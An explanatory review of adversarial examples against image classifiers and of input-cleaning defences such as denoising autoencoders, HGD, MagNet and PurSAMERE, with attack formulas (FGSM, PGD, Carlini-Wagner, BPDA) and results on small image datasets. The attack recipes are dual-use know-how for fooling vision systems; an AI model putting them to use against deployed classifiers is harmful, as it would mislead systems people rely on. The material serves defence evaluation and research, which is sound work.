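# Input-transformation defences against adversarial examples and their evaluation on small image datasets

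## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean to clean an input before classifying it?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, but an attacker can make them return a wrong label by changing a picture's pixels slightly, in a pattern computed for the purpose. The altered picture, which looks unchanged to a person, is called an adversarial example. An input-transformation defence alters every incoming image before it reaches the classifier, in the hope of removing whatever an attacker has added. The transformation may be as simple as a blur or as elaborate as a generative model that redraws the whole picture.

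Researchers have proposed many such defences and tested most of them on datasets of very small images. Other researchers later broke many of them, usually with attacks designed for the particular defence. To follow that history, a reader needs to know what counts as a small change, how attackers find one, and how much they know about the system they are attacking.

### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

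A classifier f with ten classes turns an image x into ten scores, z₁ to z₁₀, which the field calls logits. The softmax function converts these into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest one. A loss function measures how bad the answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for an image of correct class y is

L(x, y) = −log p(y).

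The loss is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry for every pixel value, and the sign of each entry gives the direction to change that value to increase the loss.

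An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a classifier mislabels it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the digits became hard for people to read, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%. The changes also carried over from one network to another. Images altered to fool a simple linear classifier caused error rates of 35.9% and 27.3% in two multi-layer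 networks that weren't used to make them, while Gaussian noise of the same average size caused no errors in either.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how very small changes to every pixel can have a large effect when they are coordinated. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions all add up and the sum shifts by εmn. If the directions of the changes are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is only about εm√n. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the coordinated shift is 28 times the random one.

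### How large a change is allowed

"Slightly" needs a number. Write δ for the difference between the altered image and the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three measures in common use:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|.

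Carlini and Wagner point out that none of these norms perfectly matches what people see, but researchers use them because they are easy to compute and compare. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Some papers scale pixel values from 0 to 255 instead, so a budget of 8 in those papers equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0 to 1 scale.

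Budgets in different norms must be converted before they can be compared. If each of n values may change by up to ε, the L2 length of the total change can reach ε√n. An L∞ budget of 0.3 on a 784-pixel digit therefore permits an L2 change of up to 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, as much as flipping about 70 pixels from black to white. An L∞ budget of 8/255 on a small colour photograph with 3,072 values permits an L2 change of up to about 1.74, as much as changing three values from one end of the scale to the other. The L∞ limit rules out such concentrated changes, however, so a change of that length must be spread over the whole image. Although 1.5 is larger than 0.3, a defence that withstands an L2 budget of 1.5 on digits has faced a far weaker attacker than one tested at an L∞ budget of 0.3.

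### How attackers find the change

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This is crude but often enough. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier to 99.2% accuracy, which fell to 6.4% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3.

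Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x(k+1) = Π[ x(k) + α · sign(∇ₓL(x(k), y)) ].

If a step moves the result outside the budget, the operator Π projects it back inside. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point near the original image, and often repeat the search from several other points in case the first search gets stuck.

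FGSM and PGD both fix the budget and look for the highest loss within it. The Carlini-Wagner attack goes the other way and looks for the smallest change that works. For a chosen wrong class t, its L2 version solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ ),

where Z(x′) are the logits. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls until class t leads every other class by a margin κ, so a large κ yields examples that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. To keep pixels in the valid range the attack writes x′ as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value. A further search finds a suitable weight c. Carlini and Wagner chose this second term after comparing seven candidates, and the best of them produced changes about three times smaller than the worst. The cross-entropy loss, which earlier authors had favoured, did badly.

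That finding matters for PGD as well, since PGD normally uses cross-entropy. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the search has nothing to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this state without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified it, together with PGD's fixed step size, as a reason why researchers overestimate robustness. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance:

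- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same method with a targeted loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling cannot affect;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for a minimal change;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image.

Croce and Hein ran the bundle of attacks on more than 50 published models. They measured lower robustness than originally reported for nearly all of them, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases.

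### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a defended system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the system. When Mądry and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained to resist attack at a fixed budget of 0.3, its robust accuracy was 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

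The classifier was the same throughout, and only the effort put into the attack had changed. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Carlini and Wagner noted that the alternative, proving a lower bound, is sounder but much harder.

### The three datasets

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. LeCun, Cortes and Burges made it by shrinking black-and-white scans to size, which introduced the grey levels in the images (*The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*). Goodfellow and colleagues describe each pixel as roughly "ink" or "no ink", and note that people can easily read the digits under quite large perturbations. This is partly why evaluations on MNIST allow such large perturbations.

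Fashion-MNIST replaces MNIST's digits with product photographs from the clothing retailer Zalando, in ten classes such as trousers, coats, sandals and bags. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) kept MNIST's exact format, so a researcher can switch datasets by changing a web address. Fashion-MNIST is harder to classify, and the same support vector machine, an older type of classifier, scored 97.3% on MNIST but 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

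CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

| Dataset | Training / test images | Size | Values per image | Usual L∞ budget | Largest L2 change within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | no settled value | – |
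| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | about 1.74 |

The budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from Mądry and colleagues, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) still uses both. Budgets have a natural upper limit, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can then do better than guess. How far results on such small images carry over to larger ones is a separate question.

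### Adversarial training, the main rival

The most direct answer to adversarial examples is to train on them. Adversarial training generates fresh adversarial examples against the current state of the network at each step of training, and teaches the network to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a contest between two optimisers:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

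where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which they solve approximately with PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that result. The strength of the attack used in training matters a great deal. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples at large budgets learned to cope with FGSM and had no resistance to PGD.

Trained against PGD, their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under a white-box PGD attack at 8/255. This training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% and required a larger network and seven extra gradient computations per training step. The protection is also largely limited to the norm and budget of the training attack. The MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack budget passed 0.3.

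### Putting a transformation in front

An input-transformation defence leaves the classifier f unchanged and applies a function g to the image x first, so the system computes f(g(x)). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many defences have this form, with g chosen so that g(x) ≈ x. The transformation should undo an attack while barely changing an ordinary image.

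Meng and Chen describe the practical advantages of cleaning inputs in *MagNet*, a 2017 defence built from autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input). Their defence does not modify the classifier, so an owner can add it to a model already in service without retraining it. It does not depend on the classifier's inner workings, so one transformation can protect many networks. It learns from normal images alone, so its designer does not have to guess which attack will be used, as someone who trains on adversarial examples must.

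One hope behind cleaning an input is that a filter which removes noise will also remove the attacker's change, which often looks like faint static. But Szegedy and colleagues showed that static of the same size is nearly harmless to a classifier. The attacker's change does harm because its pixels line up with the network's weights, and a filter that removes most of the visible grain may leave enough of that alignment to change the label.

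The other argument for cleaning inputs relies on the manifold hypothesis. Nearly every possible arrangement of 784 grey values looks like random noise, and the ones that look like digits occupy a thin region, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Szegedy and colleagues had already described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Meng and Chen reasoned that if normal images lie on the manifold and adversarial ones lie off it, a defence can either use a detector to reject inputs that are too far from the manifold or use a reformer to replace a suspicious input with a nearby image that is on or close to it. When the replacement comes from a generative model, later authors usually call this purification.

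Meng and Chen present the hypothesis as something researchers believe, and their definition of an adversarial example already excludes naturally occurring images. The definition does not establish whether all the examples attackers find lie off the manifold, or whether moving them back onto it would restore the right label.

Whatever the choice of g, the combination of g and f is itself a classifier that can be attacked. If g is smooth, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss through both parts, so an attacker can run PGD on the pair exactly as on f alone. Meng and Chen conceded that adversarial examples exist for the combined system as long as it falls short of human judgement, and that the defender can only make them harder to find. A transformation that has no usable gradient or involves random choices makes the search harder, but attackers can get around the first obstacle with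 a differentiable stand-in for the transformation (BPDA) and the second by averaging over many random draws (EOT).

### What the attacker knows

How well a transformation works as a defence depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about it. An oblivious attacker builds adversarial examples against the classifier f without knowing about the transformation g. A grey-box attacker knows the defence's design and training data but not its trained parameters, and can train a similar copy to develop attacks on. A white-box attacker knows everything about f and g except any random numbers drawn at test time.

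An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after the defence's makers have fully specified it. Running standard PGD with full access to a system is a white-box attack, but it is not necessarily adaptive. Knowing how a defence works is of little use to an attacker who does not act on that knowledge.

Papers define "black-box" differently. For Meng and Chen, a "blackbox" attacker knows everything about the classifier and lacks only the parameters of the defence, which is close to the oblivious case. Mądry and colleagues use the word for transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds examples on one network and tries them on another. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, define a black-box attacker as having no knowledge of the target model, though in some versions the attacker may query it and observe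 its outputs. They also prefer to drop the term "grey-box" and speak of white-box attacks with restricted knowledge.

Accuracy can differ widely between these settings. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate when the attacker ran PGD on the network itself. Its accuracy was 64.2% on adversarial examples made using a separately trained copy, and 86.0% on those made using a copy trained only on clean images. Mądry and colleagues list both attacks that use a copy as black-box attacks.

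## Can a denoising autoencoder remove the attacker's changes?

A defender could train a network to remove the small harmful change that turns an ordinary image into an adversarial example. The denoising autoencoder, which suits this task, already existed when researchers began looking for defences, and they have tested it against attacks since 2014.

### How the network learns to remove noise

An autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input, has two parts. An encoder turns the image x into a set of internal values h, and a decoder turns h back into an image x′. For a network with one internal layer, Catak, Sivaslioglu and Sahinbas (2020), in *A Generative Model Based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning and Linear Classifier*, write the two steps as

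h = φ(Wx + b) and x′ = φ′(W′h + b′),

where W and W′ are matrices of weights, b and b′ are offsets, and φ and φ′ are simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the squared error ‖x − x′‖² as small as possible on average.

A network with enough internal values could reach zero error by copying every pixel, and it would learn nothing about what digits or cats look like. One remedy is a bottleneck, which makes h smaller than x. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, describes others that work even when h is larger than x. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged image and has to return the undamaged one. If the damage is Gaussian noise of strength σ, the loss for a denoiser g is

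the average of ‖ g(x + σξ) − x ‖² over training images x and random noise ξ.

Copying no longer works, because the copy would include the noise.

The best possible denoiser for this loss returns the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, use a result called Tweedie's formula to write that average as

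g(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y),

where y is the noisy image and p(y) measures how common such images are. The gradient points towards more common images, so the denoiser nudges its input in that direction. This gives some mathematical support to the hope that a transformation can move adversarial examples back towards the data manifold. But the formula describes the best response to random noise, averaged over many draws. An attacker doesn't draw at random, and a denoiser with a tiny average error can still make a large error on the particular input that an attacker goes looking for.

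### Tests on handwritten digits

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tried several ways of cleaning MNIST images. They trained four classifiers: two plain networks with two hidden layers each (of 100 and 200 units), one based on an autoencoder, and a convolutional network, which scans the image for local patterns. The classifiers' error rates on clean test images were between 0.9% and 2.0%.

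Their attack looked for a change r that minimised

c‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, l),

where l is a wrong label and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. For each classifier they chose c so that the changes were as small as possible on average while still fooling it at least 99% of the time. The attack has no fixed budget and nearly always succeeds, so the useful comparison is how much distortion it needs. Gu and Rigazio defined distortion as the mean squared change per pixel.

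Gu and Rigazio first tried adding noise, assuming that adversarial examples sit in small "blind spots" and that a random change would move an image out of one. Adding Gaussian noise to the convolutional network's input and hidden layers, and averaging 20 runs, recovered a little over 35% of the adversarial examples and slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. Blurring worked better. A light blur cut the error on adversarial examples from about 100% to between 43.5% and 68.3%, depending on the classifier. A heavier blur cut the convolutional network's adversarial error to 43.8% but raised its error on clean images from 0.9% to 4.0%, and it made both error rates worse for the other three classifiers. They concluded that the blind spots must be fairly large, and that much of the adversarial change lies in fine detail, which blurring removes.

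Next they trained an autoencoder with layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units to turn adversarial examples back into the originals and leave clean images unchanged. After cleaning, the error was between 2.2% and 2.7% on adversarial examples made against the same classifier as the autoencoder's training examples, and between 2.2% and 9.2% on those made against the other classifiers. The error on clean images rose by less than half a percentage point.

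A plain denoising autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise, not adversarial examples, did nearly as well. Training with noise of strength 0.1 left errors of 4.9% to 11.5%, and training with strength 0.5 left errors of 10.0% to 16.3%.

### Attacking the denoiser and the classifier together

All these tests used oblivious attacks. But an autoencoder is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker can treat it and the classifier as a single network and compute gradients through both. Gu and Rigazio ran their original attack on this stacked network, and it succeeded again with less distortion than before.

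| Classifier | Distortion needed, classifier alone | With the autoencoder in front | With a contractive penalty instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 100 units per layer | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Plain, 200 units per layer | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

The autoencoder repaired nearly all the damage from the old attack but made the whole system easier to fool with a new one. For the convolutional network, adding the autoencoder cut the distortion needed by 60%. Gu and Rigazio reported the same weakness in the plain denoising autoencoder.

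They suggested that the training objective was the problem. The autoencoder's loss measures pixel errors without regard to the classifier, so training does nothing to prevent small errors in the directions that change a label. Each extra layer also gives an attacker more to exploit. They concluded that a defence should train the whole system together to protect the final classification.

Their own attempt, the Deep Contractive Network, dropped the separate denoiser. It borrows from the contractive autoencoder, which penalises an encoder for responding strongly to small changes in its input. Ideally the penalty would apply to the size of ∂y/∂x, the rate at which the classifier's outputs y change with the image. That was expensive to compute, so they penalised each layer's response to the layer before it:

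loss = L(t, y) + Σⱼ λⱼ ‖ ∂hⱼ / ∂hⱼ₋₁ ‖,

where t is the correct answer, hⱼ is the output of layer j and λⱼ sets the strength of each penalty.

The distortion needed to fool the classifiers rose by 8% to 27%, but the attack still succeeded every time. Clean error rose slightly in three of the four networks. Adding Gaussian noise to every layer during training achieved much of the same gain with less computation. For the 200-unit network, it raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the contractive penalty.

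### Training the denoiser on the classifier's outputs

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) also used the classifier to train their denoiser, but left the classifier unchanged. They worked on ImageNet, whose photographs span 1,000 classes and are much larger than the images in MNIST or CIFAR-10.

They first trained denoisers to match the clean image pixel by pixel. A convolutional autoencoder lost too much detail in its bottleneck, and accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. They then switched to a U-net, whose direct connections from encoder to decoder layers let fine detail bypass the bottleneck. It also predicts the noise to subtract instead of reconstructing the whole image. The U-net produced images much closer to the originals, yet the classifier got far fewer of the attacked ones right.

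To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how far the classifier's internal values at each layer were from those for the clean image. The U-net left only a small error in the pixels, but that error grew as it passed through the classifier. By the last layer, it was nearly as large as it would have been without denoising. They called this the error amplification effect.

Their solution, the High-level representation Guided Denoiser (HGD), compares the images after the classifier has processed them. Its loss is

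‖ fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x) ‖₁,

where x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised adversarial image, fₗ is the output of the classifier's layer l, and the norm adds up the absolute differences. In the main version, l is the layer of logits. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and only the denoiser learns.

| Defence on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Oblivious attack, 4/255 | Oblivious attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
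| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% |
| HGD, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |

HGD beat ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples made with several networks, and needed 30,000 clean training images instead of 1.2 million. A denoiser trained with one classifier also protected a different one, and it worked on object classes missing from its training set. A defence built on HGD came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition run by Google Brain, where it faced 156 attacks from other entrants.

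HGD's output contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images it received. Liao and colleagues inferred that the denoiser removes part of the attacker's change and also adds a change that pushes the classifier back towards the right answer. If so, HGD counters the attacks used in its training more than it restores the original image.

### The white-box test

Liao and colleagues called one of their test sets "white-box" because its examples came from an attack on the classifier they were defending. But the attack did not account for the denoiser, and they concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word under Carlini and Wagner's definitions.

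Two groups soon attacked the denoiser and classifier together. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, confirmed that HGD kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet under an oblivious attack at 2/255, but when they ran PGD through the whole system, accuracy fell to 0%. They noted that Gu and Rigazio had seen the same pattern on MNIST. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, also reduced accuracy to 0%, at 4/255, and made the system return their chosen label in 100% of attempts. They used the code and trained networks that Liao and colleagues had released, and they didn't have to modify PGD because HGD has no random steps and nothing that blocks a gradient.

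Researchers disagreed about whether security against an oblivious attacker is worth having, though nobody disputed these figures. Liao and colleagues had argued that defences against outsiders are more useful because attackers of real systems rarely have access to the model. Uesato and colleagues partly agreed. They called much of the reported white-box progress illusory, but credited HGD with real progress against attackers who have no access to the model and don't know which defence is in use.

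Athalye and Carlini replied that security of this kind is not useful. Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker solely to show that some defences failed even against an extremely weak opponent. Many earlier schemes could already withstand such an attacker. Any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, and in Athalye and Carlini's experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too.

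Athalye and Carlini's argument is stronger, at least for a published defence. The competition did measure how well HGD works against attackers who don't know it is there, but that protection lasts only while the defence is secret, and anyone could download this denoiser. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claim that HGD makes a classifier more robust to white-box attacks.

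### Adding a denoiser to a robust classifier

Adding a denoiser can make a classifier that already resists attack less robust. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested this combination on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained classifier had a robust accuracy of 43.3% against PGD, but only 7.9% with HGD in front and PGD running through both networks. Clean accuracy stayed between 82% and 83%, so a test on ordinary images would not have revealed the drop in robustness.

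Zhou and colleagues call this the robustness degradation effect. Part of the cause is that the attacker found inputs to which the denoiser added most of the distortion. The average L1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) between the attacked images and the originals rose from 7.5 before pre-processing to 18.7 afterwards.

They blamed the training examples, which came from attacks on the classifier alone. They then trained the denoiser on fresh attacks against the combined system, much as adversarial training does for a classifier. This recovered most of the lost robust accuracy, bringing it back to 41.7%. A version that also updated a classifier while training the denoiser reached 43.9%, only 0.6 percentage points above the 43.3% that the original classifier had scored without a denoiser.

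### Denoisers since 2025

Some recent studies still omit the adaptive test, in which the attacker knows about the defence. In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) put a small autoencoder in front of a vehicle detector. They added Perlin noise to the photographs, a pattern from computer graphics that doesn't depend on the detector's gradients. The noise reduced the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1, from 0.289 to 0.164, and the autoencoder raised it to only 0.170. On a stricter measure that requires exact outlines, the autoencoder slightly lowered the score. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run an adaptive test.

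*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) ran adaptive attacks on autoencoders designed for image compression, which shrink an image to a compact code and rebuild it, discarding fine detail. Most of these autoencoders failed as defences on ImageNet. One, called Hyperprior, seemed to keep 79% accuracy under white-box PGD at 4/255, but its gradients were useless to the attacker. Accuracy fell to 1% when the attack used gradients from a second network trained to imitate Hyperprior. A defence can therefore be differentiable throughout and still give a misleading result under standard PGD.

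Two compressors, MRIC and CRDR, resisted attack best in their high-realism settings, which fill in plausible texture where compression has removed the real detail. At 4/255, MRIC kept 39.0% accuracy after 10 steps of PGD. CRDR kept 36.1% after 10 steps, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. Räber and colleagues argue that realism itself makes attacks harder, and CRDR was more accurate with high realism than with low (19.2% against 7.7% after 400 steps). But the protection is modest, and accuracy on clean images with CRDR was only 62%. When they put CRDR in front of 11 classifiers that were already robust, it lowered the accuracy of every one.

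PurSAMERE reports the highest figure. It uses a denoiser as a guide and searches near the incoming image for a better one to classify. For each candidate image x, it adds noise, denoises the result and measures how far the output is from x:

R(x) = (1/σ²) · average over ξ of ‖ x − g(x + σξ) ‖².

The denoiser tends to change typical images only slightly, so the search looks for candidates with a low R. It also favours candidates whose neighbours have a low R, in case a single low value is only a quirk of the denoiser. Hoang and colleagues trained the classifier on both ordinary images and images cleaned this way.

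On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they tried three limits on how far the search could move an image:

| Search radius (L2) | Clean accuracy | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack that includes the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The settings rank in opposite orders under the two attacks. A designer who tested only against oblivious attackers would have picked the radius of 2, which is the weakest choice against an attacker who knows about the defence.

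With 200 attack steps instead of 20, PurSAMERE's strongest setting kept 67.9% accuracy on 1,000 test images. However, the attack didn't use the defence's true gradient. It ran the defence's search forwards, then computed gradients as if the search had left the image unchanged, which is the simplest form of BPDA. Du and Hill (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients through other defences that clean an image in many small steps, and found weaknesses that approximate gradients had missed. PurSAMERE has not yet been attacked this way, so 67.9% is only an upper bound on its accuracy under attack, and the true figure may be much lower.

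## How does a detector-reformer scheme such as MagNet work, and how was it beaten?

A denoiser in front of a classifier has to return an image for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, whereas MagNet can also reject inputs. Meng and Chen gave two reasons why classifiers mislabel adversarial examples. Some examples lie far from the data manifold, but the classifier must still label them. Others lie close to the manifold, in places where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet therefore uses detectors to reject distant inputs and a reformer to move nearby ones closer to the manifold.

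Each image goes to every detector, and if any detector rejects it, the system gives no label. Otherwise, the reformer reconstructs the image and the classifier labels the reconstruction. The detectors and the reformer all rely on autoencoders trained only on ordinary images.

### Rejecting images that look unnatural

An autoencoder trained on digits learns to copy digits, and it should copy anything else less well. MagNet's simpler detector uses this reconstruction error as a stand-in for distance from the manifold:

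E(x) = ‖ x − ae(x) ‖ₚ,

where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output and p selects the norm. A larger p gives more weight to the worst-copied pixels, while p = 1 counts every pixel's error in proportion. Meng and Chen used one L1 and one L2 detector on MNIST, and a single L1 detector on CIFAR-10.

The detector rejects an image whose error exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches subtler attacks but also rejects more ordinary images. Meng and Chen chose an acceptable false alarm rate, then set the threshold as low as that rate allowed on 5,000 ordinary images held back from training. On MNIST the limit was 0.1% per detector, or five images in 5,000, which puts the threshold at the sixth-largest error in the set. This procedure needs no adversarial examples, but it does not limit how many of them will fall below the threshold.

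A small adversarial change may barely affect the reconstruction error. Meng and Chen noticed that the classifier's answer to such an image could still shift a good deal once the image had passed through the autoencoder. For CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities before and after, P = f(x) and Q = f(ae(x)), using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Mᵢ), with M = ½(P + Q).

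The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate.

In practice the divergence was often close to zero for adversarial examples too, because softmax saturates. Suppose only two classes matter, and the leading logit is ahead by 30 for the original image and by 10 for the autoencoder's copy. The gap has shrunk by two thirds, but both probabilities for the leading class exceed 0.9999 and the divergence is about 0.00002. To fix this, Meng and Chen divided every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax. At T = 10 the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.73, and the divergence rises to about 0.05. Lower temperatures worked better on adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with low confidence, and higher ones on high-confidence examples. They therefore ran two of these detectors, at T = 10 and T = 40, and allowed each a false-positive rate of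 1%.

### Redrawing the images that pass

The reformer is also an autoencoder. Meng and Chen considered adding random noise instead, but noise changes ordinary and adversarial images alike and doesn't tend to move either towards natural images. Their networks were tiny, with three filters in most layers. For CIFAR-10, they trained the network as a denoising autoencoder, with Gaussian noise of strength 0.025.

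MagNet reforms every image that the detectors accept, including ordinary ones, and so loses some accuracy on clean images. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) describes a later two-pronged design that avoids this by sending images judged clean straight to the classifier and denoising only the flagged ones.

### What Meng and Chen reported

With MagNet, clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The next table shows accuracy under attack without and with MagNet. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and the iterative attacks repeat FGSM in small steps.

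| Attack | MNIST budget | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 budget | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.005 | 96.8% → 100% | 0.025 | 46.0% → 99.9% |
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.01 | 91.1% → 100% | 0.05 | 40.5% → 100% |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.005 | 95.2% → 100% | 0.01 | 28.6% → 96.0% |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.01 | 72.0% → 100% | 0.025 | 11.1% → 99.9% |
| Iterative, L2 | 0.5 | 86.7% → 99.2% | 0.25 | 18.4% → 76.3% |
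| Iterative, L2 | 1.0 | 76.6% → 100% | 0.5 | 6.6% → 83.3% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | none | 19.1% → 99.4% | none | 4.5% → 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | none | 0% → 99.5% | none | 0% → 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | none | 0% → 99.8% | none | 0% → 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | none | 0% → 92.0% | none | 0% → 77.5% |

Meng and Chen counted an adversarial example as handled correctly if MagNet either labelled it correctly or rejected it, so these figures are not robust accuracy in the usual sense. That is why MagNet could score 100% on CIFAR-10 photographs attacked with FGSM but only 86.8% on ordinary ones; presumably the detectors rejected most of the attacked images. Rejection may be good enough for a login system that can ask for another photograph, but a vehicle that rejects a picture of a road sign still hasn't identified the sign.

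Several of the MNIST attacks were also very weak. The FGSM budgets of 0.005 and 0.01 are 60 and 30 times smaller than the 0.3 that became standard. The undefended classifier already got 96.8% and 91.1% of those images right, so there was almost nothing for MagNet to correct. The CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.025 and 0.05 were more realistic, since they lie on either side of the usual 8/255 (about 0.031).

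All ten attacks were also oblivious.

### The gap between the detectors and the reformer

On CIFAR-10, larger attacks often did worse. MagNet scored 76.3% against an L2 attack with a budget of 0.25 and 83.3% when the budget doubled. An attacker who doesn't know about the detectors can set them off by making a larger change, and the attack then fails.

Meng and Chen studied this pattern by varying the confidence setting κ of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the margin by which the wrong class must lead. At low confidence the change is small, and the reformer usually restores the right label. At high confidence the change is too large for the reformer to correct but large enough for the detectors to flag. In between, the reformer has begun to fail but the detectors are not yet effective, so accuracy dips. Meng and Chen called this a window of opportunity for the attacker.

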